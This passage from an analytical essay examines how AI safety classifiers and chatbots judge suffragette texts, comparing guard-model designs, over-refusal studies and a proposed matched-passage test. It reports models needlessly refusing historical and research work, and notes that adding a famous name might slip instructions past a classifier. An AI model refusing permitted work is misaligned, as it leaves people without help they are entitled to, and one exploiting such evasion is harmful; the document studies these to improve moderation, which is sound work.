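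*AILuminate* treats arson as a nonviolent crime, a category it places among the hazards unlikely to cause physical harm. That description fits arson poorly, since a fire can endanger people, as the one at Aberuchill Castle in 1914 did when servants were inside. *HaloGuard 1.0* puts arson under violence instead, and has separate policies for terrorism and for property crime. Two guard models could therefore both flag a text about arson as unsafe but assign it to different categories, so a company that counts flagged texts by category should not compare totals from different models.

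Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains that developers can put their own description of each category in the classifier's prompt. A library could add that historical speeches are acceptable, but the model was trained on examples labelled under the original definitions and might not follow the change reliably.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a policy and a text from the developer at the time of use and reasons about both before returning a label. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy of about 400 to 600 tokens with instructions, definitions, criteria and a few borderline examples, and warns against vague words such as "usually". The developer can also ask for a short rationale and a confidence level such as "high". The threshold formula does not apply directly to this confidence level, because it is text the model writes, not a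 token probability like the one used for Llama Guard 3.

With this design, the policy's author decides how to classify property damage. Under Anthropic's property clause, the model would have to count a broken window as property damage, but the clause leaves unclear whether "promote" includes praise. A developer who wants consistent answers therefore has to define "promote" first.

Supplying the policy at the time of use makes a classifier more flexible, but its answer may still be a single yes or no. *CourtGuard* (2026), for example, includes a prompt that rewrites the MLCommons categories as a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard, with 1 for a violation and 0 for none.

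The third design covers only one technical hazard. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration built a classifier that separates concerning conversations about nuclear weapons from benign ones, and Anthropic has deployed it on conversations with Claude. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the agency supplied a list of risk indicators and checked the classifier's verdicts on more than 300 synthetic prompts.

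| Design | Example | Property damage | Praise of property damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels | Llama Guard 4 | Non-Violent Crimes | The same category |
| Policy read at the time of use | gpt-oss-safeguard | Depends on the policy supplied | Depends on the policy supplied |
| One technical hazard | Anthropic's nuclear classifier | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |

The nuclear classifier would not flag a suffragette speech, whether the speech defends arson or urges it. A similar classifier for methods of fire-setting would not flag most of *The Suffragette* but might flag the dockyard letter. This narrow scope suits anyone who wants to block practical help and leave political argument alone, but it is a weakness for a company whose rules also forbid incitement.

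Companies can combine designs. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find content on the subject and then a slower reasoning model to judge it. If a company did the same for property damage, the fast classifier would probably pick out both the Albert Hall speech and the Attack Report. A high score at that stage would mean only that the reasoning model should judge the text.

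### Tracing the Albert Hall speech and the Attack Report

The two passages share much of their vocabulary, so comparing them shows how a classifier might distinguish urging an act from reporting it. The verdicts here are predictions based on the published definitions, and nobody has measured these scores.

Suppose a student pastes in Pankhurst's Albert Hall speech and asks for a French translation. If a company checked the prompt with Llama Guard 4, the model would probably return "unsafe" and "Non-Violent Crimes", because Pankhurst told her listeners to break windows. "Violent Crimes" is also possible, because she spoke of "the enemy" and, in the transcript by Speaking While Female, mentioned "the destruction of human life in Ulster". She was accusing the Ulster leaders of inciting it, but a model that relied too much on vocabulary might attribute the violence to her.

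The company could check the chatbot's answer instead of the prompt. A French translation contains the same commands, so Llama Guard 4 might still flag it. If the student had asked why Pankhurst wanted windows broken, the answer would be an explanation and should pass. Meta notes that checking answers gives the chatbot a chance to respond safely to an unsafe prompt. In some of its internal tests, checking prompts raised the refusal rate more than checking answers did.

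The classifier should label the Attack Report "safe" in either position. The report describes crimes, but the MLCommons standard permits such descriptions, and the report neither recommends the crimes nor explains how to commit them. The partisan word "torture" might raise its score slightly.

gpt-oss-safeguard's verdict on the Albert Hall speech depends on the policy. Under a one-line rule against urging property damage, the model would probably flag the translation request. A longer rule could include an overriding exception for translating historical texts that a user supplies, unless the user wants the translation for a present-day campaign. The model could then allow the request and still record that the speech urges damage. The Attack Report should pass under either rule, though a policy banning "content about arson" would cover it.

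The same few cues probably matter in both designs, although a reasoning model can consider how they fit together.

| Cue | Albert Hall | Attack Report |
|---|---|---|
| Imperative verbs | "Go and buy your hammer" and a repeated "do so" push the score up | None, which keeps it down |
| Named targets | Windows in general, but no address: a small push up | The place of a fire: may push it up, though the fire is over |
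| Dates | The heading's date, 1912, pushes it down | Events of the past week push it down |
| Quotation marks | None around the speech in the transcript; adding them would push it down | Little effect |
| Attribution | A note naming a scholarly edition pushes it down | "Attributed by the Press" pushes it down |

Imperatives are the most useful cue, but in the transcript the order to break windows is phrased as "do so" at the end of a long sentence. A model that detects only a verb followed by its target could miss that "do so" refers to breaking windows. It would detect "buy your hammer" more easily, although buying a hammer is legal.

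Named places can mislead a classifier. The Attack Report gives the location of a burned house, while Pankhurst named no place, so a classifier using this cue alone would rate the news item as worse than the incitement. It should also consider tense, because a location matters much more in a plan than in an account of a past event.

Attribution can also mislead a classifier. *On the Warpath*, published in the Christchurch *Star* in November 1913, reported that suffragettes were suspected of destroying a tennis pavilion at Catford, then stated as fact that they had burned a mansion near Bristol. The New Zealand newspaper had no need to protect the WSPU. *The Suffragette* was more careful about the fire at Perry Bar. A classifier that treated every hedge as a sign of neutrality would wrongly judge *The Suffragette* to be the more neutral of the two newspapers.

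Officials of the period also worked from cues. They had suffragette speeches transcribed, then underlined the phrases that looked inflammatory. But they could read the whole speech before deciding whether to prosecute.

A classifier may not see a whole text at once. Astroware splits long texts into overlapping sections of fixed length, classifies each section separately, and flags the whole text if any section is unsafe. In the Albert Hall speech, the promise about human life comes several hundred words before the hammer. The date is at the top of the transcript and the source note is at the bottom. A short section could therefore contain all the commands without any of the cues that lower the score.

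This method also makes it hard to clear a whole newspaper. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless sections. If errors were independent, a harmless issue with 30 sections would have a 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%, chance of at least one false alarm. Errors in a single issue probably cluster around the same vocabulary, so the true chance could be lower. Still, a company that wants to keep newspaper archives available should report which section triggered the flag and leave the rest readable.

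### What the text does not show

A classifier's score depends only on its input. If a student and an organiser each submit the same 150 words from the Albert Hall speech and nothing else, both submissions should get the same score, and no threshold can allow one and block the other. To treat them differently, the company has to give the classifier more information or let somebody else decide.

A classifier often has no information about who is speaking. An unsigned paragraph telling women to buy hammers could come from a militant leader, a novelist or an opponent mocking that leader. Even a signature might not help if the model has learned nothing about that person.

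The same words can get a different verdict with a different audience, as with the Hartford speech. The UK emulation test depends on what readers would infer, so a classifier with no information about them has to rely on an assumed audience.

Timing also affects the verdict. The Royal Albert Hall now preserves the speech's call to rebellion in a catalogue, alongside the question an MP asked about it in Parliament, so a reader can tell that the meeting is over. A classifier that receives only the quotation lacks the best evidence that it is historical.

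Nobody can tell for certain from a text what its readers will do next. At best, a good judge reading the Broken Pane speech in *Votes for Women* could have said that an attack was likely.

Companies can supply some of the missing information by passing gpt-oss-safeguard a full chat, including the user's request and any stated purpose. *HaloGuard 1.0* judges only the user's input, so the user has to supply the context. An account's history might reveal a pattern, but using it means monitoring users more closely, which is hard to justify for a request to translate a speech.

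Even a narrow classifier with better context cannot always reach a clear verdict. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that AI providers can find it difficult to tell a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone trying to build a bomb. For the suffragette texts, it is easier to judge whether the words contain a usable method than whether the user is sincere, because any method would appear in the text itself.

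### One label for violence or three scores

Llama Guard 4's phrase "enable, encourage, or endorse" covers the dockyard letter, which offered practical help, the Albert Hall speech, which urged people to act, and the Hartford speech, which defended what the militants had done. If the model flags all three under "Non-Violent Crimes", the company's software receives the same label for each and can't use it to distinguish them. A general label for violence would have the same problem.

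The score does not solve this problem, because it does not rank texts by how useful they are to an attacker. Suppose the Hartford speech scores 0.9 because it openly defends militancy, while the dockyard letter scores 0.7 because it discusses costs and labour in dry terms. Any threshold low enough to block the letter also blocks the speech. If a company raised the threshold to 0.95 to protect historical speeches, it would also let the letter through.

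The guidance for MLCommons annotators permits common knowledge that is too general to act on, but warns against assembling available facts into a plan of action. Pankhurst's advice to buy a hammer was common knowledge, and the dockyard letter was a plan. The classifier's output does not show this difference when a label also covers encouragement and endorsement.

A better classifier would return separate scores for endorsement, urging and practical help. The table gives the results it ought to produce.

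| Text | Endorsement | Urging | Practical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartford | High | Low | Low |
| Albert Hall | High | High | Low |
| Attack Report | Low | Low | Low |
| Dockyard letter | Low | Unclear | High |

Each score could have its own threshold and action. If the score for practical help was high, the system would refuse to add or explain a method, whatever the text's politics. A high score for urging would prompt a check on the audience and the user's purpose. Endorsement alone would matter only if a company's rules forbid praise. Companies with different rules could therefore share a classifier and set different thresholds.

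OpenAI's sample policies come close to this. One, on dangerous challenges for teenagers, distinguishes between news reports without replicable detail, glorification, and facilitation. Much like the UK emulation test, it counts a portrayal as glorification only if it could encourage imitation. But the policy puts praise and direct encouragement under the same label, and it gives each text only one label. The Albert Hall speech contains both, so it needs at least two labels.

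The sample spam policy in the OpenAI guide gives each item one label for what the text contains and another for what the user requests. A classifier for suffragette propaganda could do the same. If a user pasted in a militant speech and wrote "Translate this speech", the text would score high for urging violence or property destruction, and the request would score low. "Write me a version for Saturday's march on the bank" would get a high score for the request, even if the user hadn't pasted in a speech.

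A classifier with separate scores would take more work to build. Annotators would have to make three decisions about each text, and praise is often hard to distinguish from urging when the audience is already carrying stones to throw. OpenAI has also found that adding policies to a single prompt slightly reduces accuracy, so a developer using gpt-oss-safeguard might do better to ask about practical help in a separate run, though that would take more time and computing power.

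The scores would also be of little use if all three rose whenever a text mentioned fire. Astroware's method of pairing examples could help prevent this. A developer could write three texts that share as many words as possible: an essay defending the breaking of a window, an order to break it, and a note on how to reach it unseen. Because the shared words would not predict the labels, the model would have to learn the differences in purpose and content.

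Front Page would still be hard to score because it may be a threat, which none of the three scores measures. A company that forbids intimidation, as Anthropic does, would need a fourth score for threats.

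## Testing whether a classifier separates advocacy from operational help

No one appears to have published a test of a classifier or chatbot on suffragette texts, so there is no direct evidence of how an existing system would score the Albert Hall speech against the dockyard letter. Researchers have measured related behavior, such as how often chatbots refuse to write political material and how often guard models flag harmless text about politics. Their results suggest which mistakes to look for. A test with matched versions of the same passage could then check whether practical help, militant tone or a famous name changes the result.

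### Refusals to help with breaking a rule

Early tests of needless refusal used requests that only sounded dangerous. XSTest, published in 2024, has 250 safe prompts that share words with unsafe ones, and OR-Bench later used 80,000 safe prompts. OR-Bench reports a correlation of 0.89 across 32 models between a model's safety score and its rate of needless refusals. Neither benchmark fits the Albert Hall speech well, because Pankhurst really was asking people to commit a crime.

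In *Blind Refusal* (2026), Pattison, Manuali and Lazar had a model write 1,290 short cases in which a user asks for help getting round a rule made by a government, employer, landlord or other authority. In the control cases, the rule was fair. In the others, the authority was illegitimate, the rule was bad or unfairly applied, or the user had a good reason to break it, such as civil disobedience. They then tested 18 model configurations from seven families on these cases.

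The models gave usable help in 24.6% of the 19,430 answers about rules that did not deserve obedience, compared with 4.2% of the control cases, so the quality of the rule made some difference. Danger explains some of the refusals. An automated check marked 57.4% of the cases as needing knowledge that could be harmful in itself, but the models still refused 59.6% of the rest. In more than half of the refusals, the models discussed whether the rule deserved obedience before declining to help.

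Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of the bad rules, while the GPT-5.4 configurations helped with between 7.7% and 10.8%. But Grok 4 also helped with 33.5% of the fair rules, so its higher rate of help was not a sign of better judgement.

These figures apply only loosely to the WSPU. Every user in the study wanted practical help for themselves, and none wanted a speech. The researchers also kept a case only if a politically moderate person would immediately agree that the rule was unjust. Denying women the vote passes that test now but would not have in 1912.

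### Requests for political material

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) comes closer, because its testers asked models to write things. In March 2026 they sent seven prompts about leaders and institutions in ten jurisdictions to ten models, five times each, and collected 13,524 responses. The models refused 14% of requests for a critical flyer or limerick when the target was in a place with free political speech, and 34% when it was in a place that punishes criticism of the authorities. They generally refused the flyer more often than the limerick. This may be because a protest flyer has an audience that can act on it, which human reviewers would also consider.

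Two of the prompts resemble a request for the Hartford speech. One asked for a reasoned argument that violence against a particular authority was justified, and the other asked for a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence. The models refused 94% of these requests for the freer jurisdictions and 92% for the others. Gemini 3 Flash argued the case most often, 46% of the time, sometimes citing a "right to revolution".

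Most of the ten models in the Oversight Board's audit seem to refuse advocacy of violence even without operational content. But the prompts named present-day authorities and didn't limit the violence to property, and some developers' rules forbid endorsing violence anyway. The audit also had no prompt that asked for practical help, so it can't show whether the models treat operational help as worse than advocacy.

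The Future of Free Speech, a research organisation, found that models now rarely refuse outright, though they were more restrictive about social media posts, perhaps because people can act on them. Its requests were milder, which probably explains the contrast with the 94%. It also reports that when Princeton researchers asked for posts opposing a viewpoint, some models wrote posts supporting it 22% of the time. A tester who counted only refusals would have recorded those answers as successes.

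A model's settings can also affect how often it refuses. SpeechMap, an open project that tests whether models will write contentious speech, scored Grok 4.20 at 98.2% with reasoning on and 62.6% with it off. A higher score means fewer refusals.

### Errors on political text

Guard models make some of the same mistakes. Qwen3Guard, in its strict setting, wrongly flagged 3.9% of the safe prompts in a Taiwanese test from *TWGuard* (2026). Of its 21 false positives, 18 were about politics. One of those prompts asked a chatbot to play the President of Taiwan and give a neutral analysis of the war in Ukraine. A classifier adapted to Taiwanese usage flagged only 0.2% of the safe prompts, although a Taiwanese test gave it an advantage.

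*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model that labelled 4,000 online comments. The model wrongly flagged 118 of the 3,684 harmless comments (3.2%), and the paper describes those 118 as political or emotional. The model also missed 120 of the 316 toxic comments, and the ones it missed tended to be indirect or rhetorical. Such a model would handle the WSPU's texts badly, because Pankhurst's open anger resembles the comments it wrongly flagged and the careful hints in *The Suffragette* resemble the ones it missed.

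A political topic alone may not cause errors. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) found a strong association between political topics and false positives, but adding a political prefix to texts raised the false-positive rate by only 0.26 percentage points for GPT-4, 0.60 for Llama 3.1 and 0.90 for GPT-3.5. All three models are old, and emotional wording could matter more than the topic.

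*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) is the study closest to the question of practical help. It gave models explicit criteria for what to block, and the models sometimes blocked requests that merely mentioned a harmful procedure, even though these did not match the criterion given. The study concludes that models sometimes fall back on broad safety habits. It illustrates the problem with examples, so the frequency is uncertain. The same error would cause a classifier to wrongly flag the Attack Report as a violation.

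Developers sometimes blame a benchmark's labels for false positives. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that a notable part of its model's apparent false positives were texts that arguably deserved a flag, and *CourtGuard* gives examples of harmless requests that annotators marked unsafe because the topic was sensitive. In *HaloGuard 1.0*, however, just 3% of the wrongly flagged texts had a wrong label, and the rest were the model's own mistakes. After Astroware corrected the labels, its smaller model's rate of missed violations fell from 9.5% to 3.1%, but its false-positive rate fell only from 4.3% to 3.2%.

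### Old documents and accounts of violence

Content filters have blocked ordinary historical work. *Historical Ink* (2024) used a language model to correct the spelling of scanned nineteenth-century newspapers from Latin America. This worked for most of the texts, but Microsoft's Azure service blocked some under its content policy.

Refusals were far more common in *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), where researchers used models to find themes in interviews with survivors of firearm violence. On average the models refused 44% of the requests, even though the researchers explained in the prompts that the work was research. In some refusals, the model replied that it could not discuss content that "promotes or glorifies violence", although the survivors were describing what had happened to them.

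By contrast, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) recorded rates of only 1.2% to 3.9%. Dai and colleagues asked models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues, and also ran the text through OpenAI's moderation service. Encyclopaedia articles are neutral, whereas the interviews were graphic and personal. A suffragette's account of force-feeding is closer to the interviews, so the Wikipedia rates are probably too low for much of *The Suffragette*. Dai and colleagues repeated their test every two weeks and found unannounced changes, including a sharp rise in GPT-4.1's refusals of text related to Israel in August 2025.

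A model can also process an old text but misread it. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) compares human and model labels for seventeenth-century English texts, including a letter published in 1660, and traces some disagreements to missing historical context. Only the human readers could consult other sources, so the comparison is unfair to the models, as the paper acknowledges. It is still realistic, because a moderation system usually receives an extract too.

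### Disagreement between classifiers

Two companies with similar rules can reach different verdicts because they use different classifiers. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, built more than 1.3 million sentences by combining a target group with a hateful, neutral or positive phrase. Some of the hateful sentences also had a call to action. Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Google's Perspective API to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. Scores varied more between systems for interest groups, such as animal rights activists, than for groups defined by race or sexual orientation. Part of the gap may come from differences in scoring scale, which a company could correct by setting a higher threshold for a system that gives higher scores. But the systems' ranking also changed with the target group, and no single threshold can correct that.

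*Poly-Guard* (2025) reports the widest spread in false-positive rates. On one set of harmless legal texts, Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 87.5%, Llama Guard 2 flagged all, and several other models flagged none. The rates move in steps of a tenth or a fifth, so the set was evidently small. A model can avoid every false positive by never flagging anything, so a rate of zero is meaningless without the detection rate.

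Good results on a standard benchmark do little to rule out uneven errors. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), all four classifiers scored above 0.95 on HateCheck, a well-known test of hate speech detection, but swapping the identity group in a text exposed such errors. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that adding markers of the speaker's ethnicity to the input flipped some of the models' verdicts, though larger models were steadier, so the name "Emmeline Pankhurst" might also change a verdict.

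Purpose seems especially hard to detect. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examined tweets in which people used slurs in a reclaimed, friendly sense. Agreement was low, with Cohen's kappa between −0.10 and 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard 3 overwhelmingly classified the tweets as hate.

### Testing models against their makers' rules

Another approach uses a developer's own rules as the standard. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) turned the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 2,360 prompts, collected answers from 16 models, and had models judge whether each answer followed the rule. When each company's model judged its own answers, Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64.

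The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers chose prompts of varying difficulty, so a score of 0.759 does not mean that a model broke its rules in a quarter of everyday conversations. The judges also made mistakes. One OpenAI rule required models to prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice. Judges marked answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, which would have prevented the harm. A judge that applies OpenAI's rule on extremist agendas just as narrowly might fail a good history lesson for not being critical enough. Human reviewers should therefore check a model's judgements before anyone relies on them for suffragette texts.

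### Matched versions of one passage

A direct test would change one thing in a passage at a time, so the tester can tell which change altered the classifier's verdict. The table lists a workable set of changes.

| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Attribution | Emmeline Pankhurst, 1912; an invented woman, 1912; no name or date; an invented present-day campaign |
| Wording | Quoted; newly written in the same militant tone; newly written in a flat tone |
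| Detail | A placeholder for practical detail; a placeholder for a grievance |

Combining four attributions, three wordings and two kinds of detail gives 24 versions of each passage. Sixty passages would produce 1,440 texts, which a classifier can process quickly.

Attributing a speech to an invented woman, with the date unchanged, separates the effect of Pankhurst's fame from the effect of the speech's age. If the speech scores lower under Pankhurst's name, the classifier is responding to her. A model may recognise her words even when nobody names her, so the test also uses a newly written version. Using an invented campaign avoids the influence of whatever a model has learned about a real one.

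The passages have to make sense under every heading, so testers should choose extracts that do not mention Asquith or Holloway. They should also not choose only the passages that interest them. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) avoids this problem by using the American Library Association's lists of books that drew formal complaints. Testers could use the officials' index of 1913 in the same way, together with unmarked items from the same issues.

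One version has a placeholder for the practical detail, such as "[a way into the building]", so nobody has to write or publish a real method. The matching version has "[a complaint about the government]" in the same position. Both versions contain brackets and are about the same length, so neither feature can explain a difference in score.

Placeholders can weaken the test because a classifier might correctly score "[a way into the building]" low for containing nothing usable. If the classifier takes a written policy as input, the tester can state in the policy that a placeholder stands for real detail. That instruction may have no effect on a classifier with fixed labels, but its developer could run a small private test with real detail, under secure conditions, and publish only the scores.

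Testers should give a classifier the speech alone, and then with a request such as "Translate this speech". They should run each version several times and record the date, the exact model version and whether reasoning was on. If they also test a chatbot, someone has to read its output to check for unacknowledged changes to the speech's position.

Fasching and Lelkes have shown that a design like this works on a large scale. The hateful sentences they tested included weak incitement, strong incitement, a specific call to action or none of these. The Annenberg School for Communication, where they work, says they are now studying how calls to action and incitement affect detection. That work may provide the first good evidence on how classifiers treat urging, though probably not on how they treat practical help.

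### Labels from several reviewers

The test also needs correct labels to compare with the classifier's. At least three people should independently label whether each text endorses unlawful action, whether it urges it, and whether it gives practical help. They should not see the headings, because a name at the top cannot change whether a text contains a method. Removing the four attributions leaves them 360 texts to label.

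Raw agreement is a poor measure when one answer is rare. Suppose two reviewers check 100 texts for practical help. They both say yes to 4, both say no to 92, and disagree about 4. They agree 96% of the time, but two people who nearly always said no would agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each reviewer said yes 6 times in 100, chance agreement is 0.06² + 0.94², or about 0.887. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.65, which is decent but much less impressive than the raw agreement of 96%. For three or more reviewers, testers can use Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance.

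Published figures suggest that agreement depends heavily on the question. The Oversight Board's reviewers reached an alpha of 0.964 when deciding whether a response was a refusal. In the study by Pattison and colleagues, two reviewers reached a kappa of 0.883 on whether an answer helped, deflected or refused. The model acting as judge agreed well with them on that question, but reached only 0.591 and 0.514 on whether the answer had seriously considered if the rule was just. For suffragette texts, reviewers will probably agree well about practical help and less well about endorsement. If they also disagree about practical help, the definition needs revising before anyone attributes errors to a classifier.

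Even well-trained reviewers will disagree about some texts. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of Reddit moderators, warns that treating disputed cases like straightforward ones can hide a system's weaknesses. Testers should therefore keep every reviewer's label and report results separately for agreed and disputed texts. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) treats the quarter of texts with the most disagreement as candidates for human review, a group that would probably include Front Page.

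Testers will want to recheck labels when the classifier disagrees with the reviewers. They should also recheck a random sample of cases where they agree. Otherwise they will correct only the labeling errors that lower the classifier's score and miss those that raise it.

### What the results would have to look like

The next table shows how three imaginary classifiers might score four versions of one newly written passage. A score above 0.5 means the classifier flags that version as operational help.

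| Version | Responds to practical help | Responds to tone | Responds to fame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militant, no practical detail, no name | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Militant, no practical detail, Pankhurst's name | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Flat, practical detail, no name | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Militant, practical detail, Pankhurst's name | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The classifier in the second column does what a company needs, because its score rises when practical detail appears and stays the same when the tone or the name changes. A classifier that responds to tone flags the speech and misses the dry letter. One that responds to fame is also dangerous, because anybody could get instructions past it by adding Pankhurst's name. Her name might instead raise the score if a model has learned to associate her with arson.

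A reasonable standard would be that adding practical detail changes the verdict from allowed to flagged in at least 57 of the 60 passages, while changing the name, date or tone changes it in none. Testers should set the standard before they see any scores. They should count individual score changes as well as compare averages, because changing a name can raise half the scores and lower the other half, leaving the average unchanged.

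The standard applies only to a classifier's score for practical help. A present-day heading may properly raise the score for urging crime. A classifier such as Llama Guard 4, which has a single label for enabling, encouraging and endorsing crime, would probably fail.

### How much sixty passages can prove

A classifier that gets all sixty passages right may still make a fair number of errors on others. If its true error rate is p, its chance of getting all sixty right is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%. A tester who sees no errors can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 5%. A single error would raise that limit to nearly 8%.

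Dividing 3 by the number of passages tested without an error gives a rough upper limit on the error rate. Showing that the rate is below 2% takes about 150 passages with no errors, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. The seven test passages judged by hand are far too few, because a classifier that got all seven right could still be wrong about a third of the time.

The 24 versions of each passage do not solve this problem, because they share most of their words and a classifier that misreads one will often misread the others. The effective sample size is closer to 60, the number of passages, than to 1,440, the number of versions. Even 60 is too high if most of the passages come from the same few speeches. The result also applies only to texts like those in the sample, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a modern group's posts.

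### Rare texts and false alarms

A classifier can pass such a test and still produce mostly false alarms, because operational texts are rare. Suppose 20 of an archive's 10,000 texts contain operational content. A classifier that detects 95% of these finds 19. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,980 texts, it adds about 200 false alarms, so only 19 of its roughly 219 flags, or about 9%, are correct.

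| Operational texts in 10,000 | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 2% | 19 | 200 | 9% |
| 20 | 95% | 0.1% | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| 20 | 90.5% | 4.3% | 18 | 429 | 4% |
| 5 | 95% | 2% | 5 | 200 | 2% |
| 5 | 95% | 0.1% | 5 | 10 | 32% |

The third row uses the published error rates, before label correction, of the smaller *HaloGuard 1.0* model. Those rates come from a general safety benchmark, so they are only a rough guide to how the model would perform on an archive.

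The last two rows use a rate of one text in 2,000, which is about the proportion of extremist documents that *Beyond the pale* (2026) found in a sample of language model training text. The paper describes this figure as an imprecise lower bound. But many extremist documents contain no method, so operational texts could easily be rarer than that.

Reducing false positives helps much more than improving detection. If the classifier in the first row caught all 20 operational texts, still only about 9% of its flags would be correct. Cutting its false-positive rate from 2% to 0.1% instead would raise that share to 66%. But to prove a rate as low as 0.1%, a developer needs the classifier to label the 3,000 texts mentioned above without error, and few archives have that many labelled texts.

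Whether 9% precision is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If the software blocks every flagged text, it removes about 200 harmless documents from the archive. If a person instead spends three minutes reviewing each one, the 219 flagged texts take about 11 hours, compared with 500 hours for reading everything. Even a mediocre classifier is useful for this kind of screening, although this one misses one operational text in twenty.

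A second classifier could check the flags first. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 18 correct flags and 4 false ones. The improvement would be smaller if both classifiers reacted to angry political language, because their mistakes would then be correlated.

A low overall false-positive rate can also hide errors concentrated in one kind of text. If the archive contains 400 militant speeches and all 200 false flags are on them, the classifier has wrongly flagged half of the speeches, even though its overall rate is still 2%. A library that wants to keep Pankhurst's speeches available should therefore ask a vendor for a separate false-positive rate on militant texts without practical detail.

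## Whether the justice of the cause should change the verdict

In the matched-passage test, a classifier makes an error if Emmeline Pankhurst's name changes its verdict on practical help. Some people would say her cause should change the verdict on everything else. Women were right to demand the vote, and Parliament eventually agreed, so it seems perverse to treat their leader like any other speaker who tells a crowd to damage property.

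There are at least four possible rules. The first ignores the cause. The second makes an exception for people who have no vote, and the third makes one for property damage that harms no one. The fourth allows all advocacy and forbids only practical help. The table applies these rules to texts whose audience could act on them at the time, and assumes that neither exception covers practical help.

| Text | Ignore the cause | Except people without a vote | Except damage that spares people | Forbid only practical help |
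|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Hall speech, 1912 | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed for windows | Allowed |
| The same speech by a man with a vote | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed for windows | Allowed |
| A woman without a vote urges others to injure a minister | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| The dockyard letter | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

### A rule that ignores the cause

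Every campaign believes its cause is just, so every campaign would claim an exception for just causes. MPs unintentionally showed this on 2 November 2005, when they debated the clause on glorifying terrorism that became part of the 2006 Act. Opponents argued that the clause would criminalise praise for admirable rebels, citing the African National Congress (ANC), the militiamen in George Orwell's *Homage to Catalonia*, Karen fighters in Burma, Catholic martyrs and Robin Hood (Hansard, 2005).

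Alan Simpson, a Labour MP, gave the example of people like himself who had pledged to pull up genetically modified crops. Another MP, whose constituency had suffered attacks by animal rights extremists, said that the extremists' defenders regarded laboratories as places of torture. He disagreed, but if the law excused damage in a just cause, a court would have to decide whether those defenders were right.

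In March 2026, Lord Weir, a Northern Irish unionist, argued for ignoring the cause. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), a copy of the official record, quotes him as saying that "we judge terrorism not by its motivation but by its words and actions".

But a rule like this favours whoever already holds power. The Labour MP John Denham pointed out in 2005 that the bill would make it a crime to encourage any of the groups resisting Russia in Chechnya, while anyone could still say Russia had not killed enough Chechens. Another MP thought it odd that Britain could go to war to overthrow Saddam Hussein while a person who urged Iraqis to do it themselves might face prosecution.

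Denham also doubted that the authorities would ignore the cause in practice. He said the Attorney General would have to make "a political choice" about which kinds of encouragement to prosecute. Twenty years later Lord Carlile called prosecutors' discretion one of the most important protections in the constitution. Both men could be right, since discretion can protect a sympathetic defendant without anyone having to explain why. A company's moderators can likewise let a post through because they sympathize with its cause. The company can test for this by giving them matched texts from movements they like and dislike.

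The bias towards governments matters most where people have no lawful way to replace their government. Women were in that position in 1912, and the next rule is based on it.

### An exception for people without a vote

The House of Lords considered this argument on 3 July 2025, when it debated the order to ban Palestine Action. Lord Hain, a Labour peer and former anti-apartheid campaigner, said that such an order could have been used to suppress the suffragettes. He reminded peers that members of their House had denounced these women, whom the country now treats as heroines (Parallel Parliament, *Terrorism Act 2000 (Proscribed Organisations) (Amendment) Order 2025 Debate*, 2025).

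Lord Pannick, a barrister, interrupted to ask whether there was not "a fundamental distinction" between Nelson Mandela and the suffragettes on one side and a society where everybody can vote on the other. Hain conceded the point. He then said that spraying paint on military aircraft seemed "positively moderate" compared with what the suffragettes did, and that those accused of it should be prosecuted for criminal damage.

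Hain doesn't answer Pannick, because he changes the subject from whether campaigners have a lawful remedy to how much damage they do. His reply is still a reasonable argument against banning a whole group.

Pannick's distinction has support in philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that civil disobedience is easiest to justify against clear violations of equal basic liberties, such as denying some people the vote. He added that people should normally have tried lawful, good-faith appeals to the majority first and failed. Women in 1912 easily met the first condition and had a good case that they met the second.

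The exception is also practical, because a reviewer can apply it without admiring the cause or guessing whether it will succeed. Even a reviewer in 1913 who thought women's suffrage was a terrible idea knew that women could not vote in parliamentary elections.

But an exception for people without a vote does not separate acceptable methods from unacceptable ones. In the table, it helps the woman who urges others to injure a minister as much as it helps Pankhurst. It also gives odd results about who qualifies. Frederick Pethick-Lawrence, a man with a vote, could not have used it, though he stood trial beside Pankhurst on the same charge. A woman of 25 would have kept her exemption until 1928. Today it would cover children, convicted prisoners and many foreign residents, who cannot vote in British general elections.

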